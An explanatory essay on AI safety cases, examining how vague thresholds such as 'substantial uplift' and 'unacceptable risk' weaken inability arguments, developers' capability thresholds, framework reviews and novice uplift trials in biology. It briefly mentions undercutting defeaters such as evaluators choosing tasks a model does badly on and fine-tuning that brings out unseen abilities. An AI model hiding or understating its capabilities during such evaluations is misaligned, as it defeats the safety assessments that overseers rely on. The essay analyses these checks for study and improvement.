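# Vague thresholds and compounding uncertainty in AI safety cases

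## What is a safety case, and where do vague words enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write one for a nuclear plant or a railway, reviewers check it for flaws, and permission to operate depends on whether they find it sound. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been applying the method to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. In these safety cases, a series of premises, often starting from test results, leads to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release.

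Engineers are familiar with uncertainty in test results, but the wording of AI safety cases adds a further difficulty. A case may conclude that a model poses no "unacceptable" risk because it gives criminals no "substantial" help, and neither word has a sharp boundary.

### From Windscale to frontier AI

A much-cited definition of a safety case comes from Britain's Defence Standard 00-56, which asks for an argument that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, which led the British nuclear industry to adopt safety cases in 1965. Other industries mostly adopted them after their own disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire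 of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Aviation and carmaking also use safety cases.

Under this system the regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, works out how to meet it and argues that the plant does. The main reason for preferring goals to fixed rules is that rules fall behind when an industry changes quickly. But a goal stated in general terms leaves room for dispute about what would meet it. The argument became more formal over time. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s and the practice of breaking it into separate claims to the 1990s. Safety cases have a mixed record. A review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 showed how the method can become a paperwork exercise, and Habli and colleagues concede that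 critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) set out an early framework for advanced AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, October 2024) sketched a case built on capability red lines, levels of ability that the developer must show the model has not reached. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Its guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from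 rewards, and not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the "new processes" it had introduced (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

Some safety engineers think the AI field uses the term "safety case" without following much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers tend to write the case after they have built the model, to justify its release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in testing. Their objection also applies to wording, because a case that relies on late test results has only a few steps between a score and the word "safe", and the vague terms appear in those steps.

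### The cyber-misuse template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such steps for one kind of harm, the use of a model in cyberattacks. The *top claim*, which is the conclusion of the case, reads "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". (A full safety case would place this beneath a still wider claim that covers biological weapons, loss of control and other dangers, which the template leaves out of scope.)

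The template is an *inability argument*, which claims that the system is safe because it could not cause the harm even with every safeguard switched off. A developer who cannot show this may argue instead that safeguards would stop the system, or that it could do harm but reliably will not. Clymer and colleagues add deference, in which humans rely on the judgement of trusted AI advisers. They expected developers to rely on inability first and move to the other arguments as models grew stronger. Inability is the easiest of these arguments to follow, so it is the best one for examining how the wording works.

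A *subclaim* is a premise that supports a claim above it. The template supports its top claim with two subclaims: the system would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods, and it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with a stated baseline, such as internet access alone. The template divides the subclaim about conventional attacks into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the risk model that Goemans and colleagues work through in full, a "technical non-expert" (a data analyst, say, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend) looks for and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

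Nobody can test that directly, so the evaluators use capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. In these exercises, the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The argument rests on a result that anyone can check, for example that the model scored no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice", a person with one to three years of professional experience.

Each step upwards needs a *side-claim*, a stated condition under which the inference is sound. Failure on the exercises shows real-world inability only if the exercises resemble real attacks closely enough. Dividing a risk into parts works only if the list of parts is complete and risks that are acceptable individually do not add up to an unacceptable total. Bloomfield and Rushby want side-claims strong enough to make every step deductive, meaning that the claim above must be true if the subclaims and the side-claim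 are true. Any doubt about the argument is then a doubt about a particular statement, which a reviewer can identify.

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or an inference. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which provide evidence that the claim is false. The template lists several undercutting defeaters. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly on, or a hostile state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws and so bring out abilities that the evaluators never saw. A log of a novice using the model to break into a power company's network would rebut the claim.

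Goemans and colleagues say that upper claims "tend to be vague" and that lower ones are specific. This is true of the main line of the argument, but the side-claims contain vague words at every level. The exercises count as adequate if failure on them implies that the risk model is "of no concern". The search for better prompts may stop once no spurious failures appear and further effort brings diminishing returns. The template's definition of uplift requires the attacker to reach the level of the next tier up, but this only shifts the vagueness to the tiers, since the apprentice tier also includes "less-skilled hackers for hire".

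Vague words affect even the side-claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover all possible attacks. Goemans and colleagues treat this claim as logically true because the two categories are opposites. But they define conventional attacks as using techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and novel attacks as using methods that are currently unknown. An attack that criminals have tried twice and that defenders only half understand does not clearly fit either definition.

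The template also treats every claim as simply true once the evidence has been given, a simplification that Goemans and colleagues acknowledge. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ask how strongly a reader should believe the same template's top claim. They use the example of a weather forecast. If a forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have come true 19 times in 20, the 95% measures trust in the forecast and is not part of the prediction. *Confidence* in this sense is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim being true, and *doubt* is one minus that probability. A developer can gain confidence by making a weaker claim. "No cyber risk at all" is a strong claim that deserves little confidence, whereas it is easier to believe that losses above a stated sum have at most a stated probability.

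### Uncertainty, vagueness, ambiguity and underspecification

Confidence is the right measure of a premise only when there is a fact to be confident about. A premise can be unsettled for other reasons, which need different remedies.

*Uncertainty about facts* is the familiar kind. For example, the claim that the evaluators drew out everything the model can do is either true or false, though the evaluators may be unable to tell which. More fine-tuning, better data or an outside review would give the assessor grounds to raise or lower the probability that it is true.

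*Vagueness* is different, because a vague term has borderline cases that more information about the facts would not obviously settle. "Unacceptable risk" is an example. Even if reviewers knew exactly how many extra attacks a model would cause and how much harm each would do, some totals would be plainly unacceptable, some plainly tolerable, and some borderline. People also disagree about what is "unacceptable" because they weigh harms against benefits differently, but that is a separate problem. Two reviewers with identical values could still be unable to identify the one extra attack that makes an acceptable risk unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues chose a threshold stated in words, knowing that it leaves "significant room for interpretation". In their view, a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that the field does not yet have.

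A word is *ambiguous* when it has several distinct meanings, even though each may be clear. In the template, "uplift" means a rise in an attacker's skill from one tier to the next. It could equally mean that an attacker with the same skill launches more or larger attacks, a meaning Goemans and colleagues leave to later work. A model might provide no uplift in the first sense but a great deal in the second. The remedy is to say which meaning is intended or to write a separate claim for each.

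*Underspecification* is the omission of a detail that a claim needs. The top claim includes the word "deploying" but doesn't specify how the system will be deployed. A developer can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose files the public has downloaded, so the claim may be true for the first kind of release and false for the second. To fix this, whoever writes the case only has to add the missing detail, as Goemans and colleagues say a real safety case should.

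Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case that rests on the claim "Passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so they fix the claim by rewriting it as N successive demands without failure and no other failures. Rewriting helps less with a vague word. An author can replace "substantial" with the exact phrase "at least a factor of 2", but the 2 doesn't come from the word's ordinary usage. A reviewer may ask why the threshold isn't 1.5 or 3, and the author can't answer by testing the model further.

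### A running example

The following is a simplified inability argument, with invented numbers, that I made up for illustration. It concerns novices who attempt a harmful task with a model's help. "Success" means the share of novices who complete the task, and the baseline is success with internet access alone. If 5 in 100 succeed with the internet alone, a rise by a factor of 2 would mean that 10 in 100 succeed with the model.

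| | Premise | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model scored below a set mark on tests. | 0.97 |
| 2 | The tests drew out the model's full ability. | 0.90 |
| 3 | A model below that mark raises novices' success by less than a factor of 2. | 0.87 |
| 4 | A rise below a factor of 2 is not "substantial uplift". | none yet |
| 5 | Without substantial uplift, deployment poses no unacceptable risk. | 0.95 |

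The conclusion is that deployment poses no unacceptable risk. Premise 1 is a measurement, and its doubt of 0.03 allows for scoring errors. Premise 2 is the template's claim about elicitation, with a doubt of 0.10. Premise 3 has the largest doubt, 0.13, because it extrapolates from a score on exercises to what people would manage in the real world.

Premise 5 has a doubt of 0.05 because harm might arise from something other than a rise in novices' success. It also contains a vague word, "unacceptable". To keep the example simple, suppose a regulator has already set a limit on acceptable harm. Goemans and colleagues likewise assume that someone outside the safety case has settled this. The 0.95 is then the assessor's confidence that harm would stay within the limit, using premise 4's sense of "substantial uplift".

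Premise 4 is a *bridging premise*, which links a measured result to the worded threshold. The argument needs it because premises 1 to 3 lead to a statement about a factor of 2, premise 5 requires a statement about substantial uplift, and nothing else in the case connects them. Premise 4 is a decision about how to use the word "substantial", not a finding about the model or about novices. An assessor could estimate the chance that a particular regulator will accept the decision, but that would be a forecast about the regulator, and a regulator can accept a poor definition.

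The reviewer in this example must decide whether to treat premise 4 as true, true to some degree, neither true nor false, or a rule that someone with authority has to set. The reviewer must also work out how the doubts in premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 add up, given that each doubt looks tolerable on its own.

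## How do AI developers and regulators define a dangerous capability?

The policies that AI developers publish are one place to start when interpreting "substantial" in premise 4. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which the risks from a model would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions. Twelve developers have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The main tool in these frameworks is the *capability threshold*, a described level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

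The exact wording can matter in law because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

### Compute, capability and risk

Thresholds can be based on things other than capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and with risk thresholds, which state what likelihood and severity of harm is too high.

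| Threshold | Example | How sharp is it? | How closely does it track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The EU AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Very sharp | Poorly |
| Capability | Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people to make certain weapons | Only as sharp as its wording | Better than compute |
| Risk | US aviation allows a failure that prevents safe flight at most once in a billion flight hours | Sharp on paper, but estimates for AI are unreliable | Directly |

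A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations sets a clear cutoff, but there is some room to dispute whether a model exceeded it because developers have no standard method of measuring compute, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The larger problem is that compute is a poor guide to danger. But a developer can forecast it before training begins, so Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

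Risk thresholds are common in older industries, and regulators nearly always express them as numbers. British nuclear regulators call the risk of killing a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Neither term applies to the hundredfold range in between.

For AI, the difficulty is in estimating the risk. Suppose that a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.01% to the chance that a terrorist acquires a biological weapon, and that experts' estimates run from 0.001% to 0.1%. The limit is exact, but nobody can tell whether the model exceeds it because the facts are uncertain. Raman and colleagues warn that the plausible range may be very broad for rare or novel catastrophes.

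Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk it would accept, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where estimated risk would exceed the limit. The company then relies mainly on the capability threshold, because capabilities are easier to evaluate than risks. In the running example, this method would give premise 4 a justification. The regulator has already set a limit on acceptable harm, so an assessor could estimate how large a rise in novices' success would breach it and call any rise that large "substantial". The factor of 2 would then depend on an uncertain risk estimate and on the regulator's choice of limit.

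Choosing how much risk to accept involves weighing harms against benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do this. They also warn that companies facing a numerical limit may produce artificially low risk estimates. But a company that sets its limit in advance is less able to persuade itself later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

In late 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such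 as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

### The current wordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, each with its own safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic says a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The standard for these safeguards is therefore also vague.

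OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework was being rewritten. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it placed a model called Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

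Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened the definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a level. Applying safeguards early makes the exact position of each threshold less important. In April 2026 the company added another set of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

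The EU leaves much of the wording to developers. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Code's second draft, quoted by Raman and colleagues, called for companies to describe the conditions under which they would stop because their safeguards could not keep risk below "an unacceptable level". Each company would have had to define "unacceptable" for itself, a word that was also a problem in the top claim of the cyber-misuse template. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices fit the Code and Californian law, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

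### Three definitions, phrase by phrase

A complete definition of a dangerous capability would specify who gets help, what the baseline for comparison is, what the task is, how reliably it must be done, and how much help counts. The table applies these questions to Anthropic's two weapons thresholds and to the plain-language summary of the Critical cyber level in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

| | Anthropic: known weapons | Anthropic: novel weapons | OpenAI: Critical cyber level |
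|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help? | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | A "well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Nobody in particular, since the model does the work |
| Compared with what? | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | No comparison needed |
| To do what? | Create or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and deploy it | Design a new agent and deploy it, from start to finish | Find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them |
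| How reliably? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| How much counts? | "Significantly help" | Enough to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists | "Many well-protected systems", with limited human guidance |

The phrase "significantly help" in the threshold for known weapons is vague. In the running example, a model that raised novices' success from the baseline of 5 in 100 to 6 would hardly help significantly, and one that raised it to 50 plainly would. If a model raised it to 9, a reviewer could know everything about the novices and still be unsure whether the model had significantly helped them.

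A simpler problem is that Anthropic doesn't specify the baseline, which could be internet access alone or the internet plus older AI models. The choice could decide the result, because a new model might help attackers much more than a search engine does but only slightly more than last year's model. Anthropic could fix this with a footnote, as it did for novel weapons. It could also specify how much money and time the would-be attackers have, as Goemans and colleagues did in the cyber-misuse template.

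Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is vaguer about the severity of harm than its threshold for novel ones. Known weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", where both "serious" and "catastrophic" are vague. For novel weapons, Anthropic says it means events at least comparable to COVID-19. Elsewhere in the policy, it says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", and it covers the specific thresholds in laws such as California's in separate documents.

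Anthropic has also changed how it describes help with novel weapons. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Under the current wording, revised in May 2026, the test is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. This is an improvement because a reviewer can compare the model with a kind of person instead of judging an amount of help in the abstract.

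The phrase "functionally substitute" is still somewhat vague. A specialist answers questions but also notices mistakes that nobody asked about, so a model that answered well but often missed such mistakes would be a borderline substitute. Anthropic's figure of "hundreds" for the number of such specialists is also rough, but this matters little because a verdict is unlikely to depend on whether there are 300 or 600.

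None of the three definitions includes a success rate. A team "could" build a weapon with a model's help even if only one such team in a thousand would succeed, and a model that develops a working exploit once in a thousand attempts can in some sense develop exploits. To fix this, the definitions would need to state a rate, or at least say that the ability must be dependable.

OpenAI's summary avoids the baseline problem because it describes what the model can do, not how much it helps anyone. But "many" and "well-protected" are vague, and "the right tools and access" is unspecified. The condition that the model works "without a person guiding each step" could mean that no person guides any step, or only that a person does not guide every step. An attack in which a human chose the target and approved the final move would count only under the second reading.

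A more precise term can also set a threshold at the wrong point. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and criticizes its use of "automating", because AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work, and a threshold based on automation would miss this.

### What reviewers found

Stelling and colleagues checked how common these gaps are. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 pairs of framework and criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so developers could close much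 of the shortfall with known methods.

The scores were especially low for defining how much risk a company will tolerate, with every developer below 25%. Stelling and colleagues blame subjective words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which the companies used without measurable conditions. They also object to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in passages about major decisions, including whether to pause development. These phrases are a separate problem from vague thresholds, because a company that "may consider" a pause has committed to very little even if everyone agrees that a model has crossed the threshold.

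One proposed remedy is a pair of measurable indicators, one for risk and one for safeguards. If a model reaches a set level on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a set level on theirs. If they can't, the company pauses. The company should use a risk model to set both levels and explain why the safeguards would be enough. A company that skips this work still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders can only infer that level from the precautions it takes.

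There are reasons to treat the percentages with caution. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They took their benchmark from earlier work whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the evaluators. They scored the 2025 frameworks, so Anthropic's 34% applies to the policy it had before its February 2026 rewrite.

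Raman and colleagues give more modest advice, asking for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They suggest identifying "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with appropriate base cases, and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. A base case supplies the missing baseline, but someone must still decide how large an increase over it counts as "substantial".

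Anthropic used to specify more in advance. In October 2024 it replaced its requirement for predefined tests with a requirement for a general case that a model was far enough from the threshold, arguing that predefined tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure.

### When the threshold contains a number

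Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a factor of 2, like the running example. A developer's models could reach this threshold by replacing all of its research staff, or through a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress that it would see without significant contributions from AI. It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, rather than to more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

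Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years produce a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so the yearly gain has to rise from 9-fold to 81-fold, not 18-fold.

Anthropic revised the threshold several times before reaching this wording. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken an earlier version to mean either that AI progress had doubled or that researchers' productivity had. Researchers who do twice as much work do not necessarily produce twice the progress, and Anthropic chose the first meaning. In July it addressed a case the wording had left open, deciding that steady or slowing progress would not count even if progress would be far slower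 without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic measures the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" but doesn't specify an index, and different indexes could give different rates. Anthropic could fix this by naming one. The phrase "substantially attributable" is harder to fix. If progress had exactly doubled and everyone agreed that automation caused 40% of the increase, with new staff and extra chips causing the rest, people could still disagree about whether 40% is substantial, and more data wouldn't settle it. Even the 40% would depend on a convention for dividing the credit, because better algorithms and more computing power multiply each other's effects.

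Anthropic's baseline has the same weakness. Anthropic compares current progress with both the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" and the fastest rate it has seen under that condition over at least three generations of models. To choose those generations, somebody has to decide when AI's contribution to research became significant, so the figure that Anthropic doubles depends partly on how they interpret that vague word.

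The running example has a clearer baseline, because evaluators can count how many novices succeed with internet access alone, but its factor of 2 is still stipulated.

### Would independent evaluators agree?

The companies at Seoul also accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". One way to check whether a threshold meets this standard is to give independent evaluators the same evidence and see whether they reach the same verdict. If they disagree, differences in their data can't be the cause.

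The evaluators might still disagree about the facts, because they can draw different conclusions from the same test results. It would help to run the test in two stages, first asking the evaluators for their estimates and then asking what verdict they would reach given an agreed figure. Suppose two reviewers of the running example accept that novices' success rises from 5 in 100 to 9 in 100, a factor of 1.8. If only one of them calls this substantial, they disagree about premise 4, and another trial with novices wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

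Agreement among evaluators would be weaker evidence that a threshold is good. They would rarely argue about whether a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, even though compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. They might also agree on how to apply a vague word because they share professional habits, and a newcomer with the same evidence could then reach a different verdict.

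Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that leading indicators showed acceleration by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold.

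The disagreement was narrower than it sounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The estimate was so close to the threshold of 2 that a small error could change the conclusion. The cause of the acceleration was also unclear. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 acceleration, but believed its models had been a "key factor" in sustaining the faster trends.

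In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that readers cannot assess that decision because some of the forecasts behind it remain confidential.

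## Can measurement make "substantial uplift" precise?

Premise 3 of the running example is an extrapolation from a model's test score to what novices could do with its help. An *uplift study* measures that help more directly. Researchers give the model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the results. A good study could reduce the 0.13 doubt about premise 3, but it can't settle premise 4, the rule about what counts as "substantial".

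### How an uplift study works

The most rigorous design is a randomized controlled trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about and randomly assign each person to one of two groups. One group gets the model and the internet, while the baseline group gets only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare them on an outcome chosen beforehand, such as the share who finish. The *effect size* measures how much the groups differ on that outcome.

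Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't. It tends to even out such differences, and it lets statisticians calculate how large a gap luck alone might produce. They usually report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well.

A trial can still go wrong in several ways, many of them listed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). People in the baseline group may secretly use a model, or the developer may update the model halfway through. The outcome measure may reward fluent writing instead of the skill being tested. Even a flawless trial covers only certain people, tasks and models, so the guidelines advise against treating one study as evidence about AI in general.

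Another problem, according to the guidelines, is that organisations mean different things by "uplift". RAND, a research institute, has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, whereas OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next. This is ambiguity rather than vagueness, so it is easy to fix.

### Four ways to count uplift

Researchers who agree that uplift means better human performance must still choose how to express it. They could report the difference between two success rates, their ratio, the time saved, or the expected added harm. The table shows all four measures for three harmful tasks, using invented numbers. Task A is the task from the running example, with the success rate rising to 9 in 100.

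| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the internet alone | 5 in 100 | 40 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Success with the model | 9 in 100 | 56 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Difference | 4 points | 16 points | 2 points |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Time saved by those who succeed | 2 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| Harm from each success | 20 units | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Added harm per 100 attempts | 80 units | 16 units | 20 units |

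A regulator would worry most about task B if they looked at the difference or the time saved, task C if they looked at the ratio, and task A if they looked at added harm. For a single task with a fixed baseline, the difference and the ratio always rank two models in the same order. Their rankings can differ when one threshold has to cover tasks of unequal difficulty, as the thresholds in developers' frameworks usually do.

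*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio, partly because it has no units and so allows comparisons between studies that score performance differently. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. If people could not do the task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But a small trial can't easily distinguish a task that people can't do without the model from one that they rarely do successfully. If nobody in a baseline group of 76 succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 4%.

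A high baseline also limits how large the ratio can be. If 55 in 100 people can already do a task, a model that helped all 100 succeed would give a ratio of only 1.8, so no improvement on that task could count as substantial under the running example's factor of 2.

Amazon researchers chose a threshold based on the difference. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. They called uplift "material" if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale. Where specialists estimated a plan's chance of success, this means 10 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% would therefore be large enough, but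 a rise from 5% to 14% would not, although it nearly triples the chance.

Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological scenario. They also asked whether specialists rated at least 10% of the model's instruction as expert-level, and the model met this criterion in all four scenarios. They chose the 10% threshold after discussion with specialists, but nothing in the data required it. A 20% threshold would have excluded the biological scenario, where the figure was 19%.

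One way to choose among the measures is to start from the harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends defining uplift using an explicit model of the risk. Added harm is the measure closest to what a regulator cares about, but it is also the hardest to estimate, for the same reasons that make risk thresholds unreliable for AI. Researchers can count successes in a trial, but not the casualties that each success would cause.

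### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

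The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

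The researchers then pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions.) They estimated an 85.5% chance that the models helped at all. Other results also suggested a benefit. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. But the researchers had not planned the pooled analysis in advance (it was *post hoc*), so it deserves less trust than a planned one with the same result.

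A reader can therefore cite this trial for either "no uplift" or "some uplift". The planned comparison found no significant difference, while the best overall estimate is a modest gain. These findings are compatible, because failing to detect a difference does not prove that the models gave no help.

To show that an effect is small, researchers need a different procedure. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend *equivalence testing*, in which researchers name the smallest effect that would worry them and check whether the data rule out anything that large. Their example is a fivefold rise. Both intervals from Hong and colleagues have an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial is reassuring if the smallest worrying effect is a fivefold rise, but it can't rule out the twofold rise in premise 4.

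The researchers need that figure before they recruit anyone, because it determines how many people the trial needs. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices succeed with the internet alone. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 10 in 100, a trial like this one would need about 470 people in each group. To detect a rise to 25 in 100, it would need only about 50 in each. The researchers therefore can't use the trial to find out how much uplift is worrying.

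The trial's age is another limit. Its participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and newer models could help novices more. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they use faster tests. Righetti proposes running trials like this one about twice a year to check those tests. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

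The trial's measurement of what novices can do without AI is probably its most lasting contribution. Righetti says that experts had disagreed widely about this, and that knowing it would make it easier to interpret a later finding, such as a gain of 15 percentage points. From the trial's baseline of 6.6%, that gain would more than triple the success rate. Even this baseline may not last, since Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to create an internet without AI.

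### Proxy tests and incomplete elicitation

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used models of the same generation but reached a very different figure. It gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval begins just above where Hong and colleagues' intervals end.

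The studies are compatible because answering questions about laboratory work is a different task from doing it. The abstract of the computer study concludes that models "substantially uplift novices", while the abstract of the laboratory trial concludes that models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. But neither abstract defines how large an increase must be to count as substantial.

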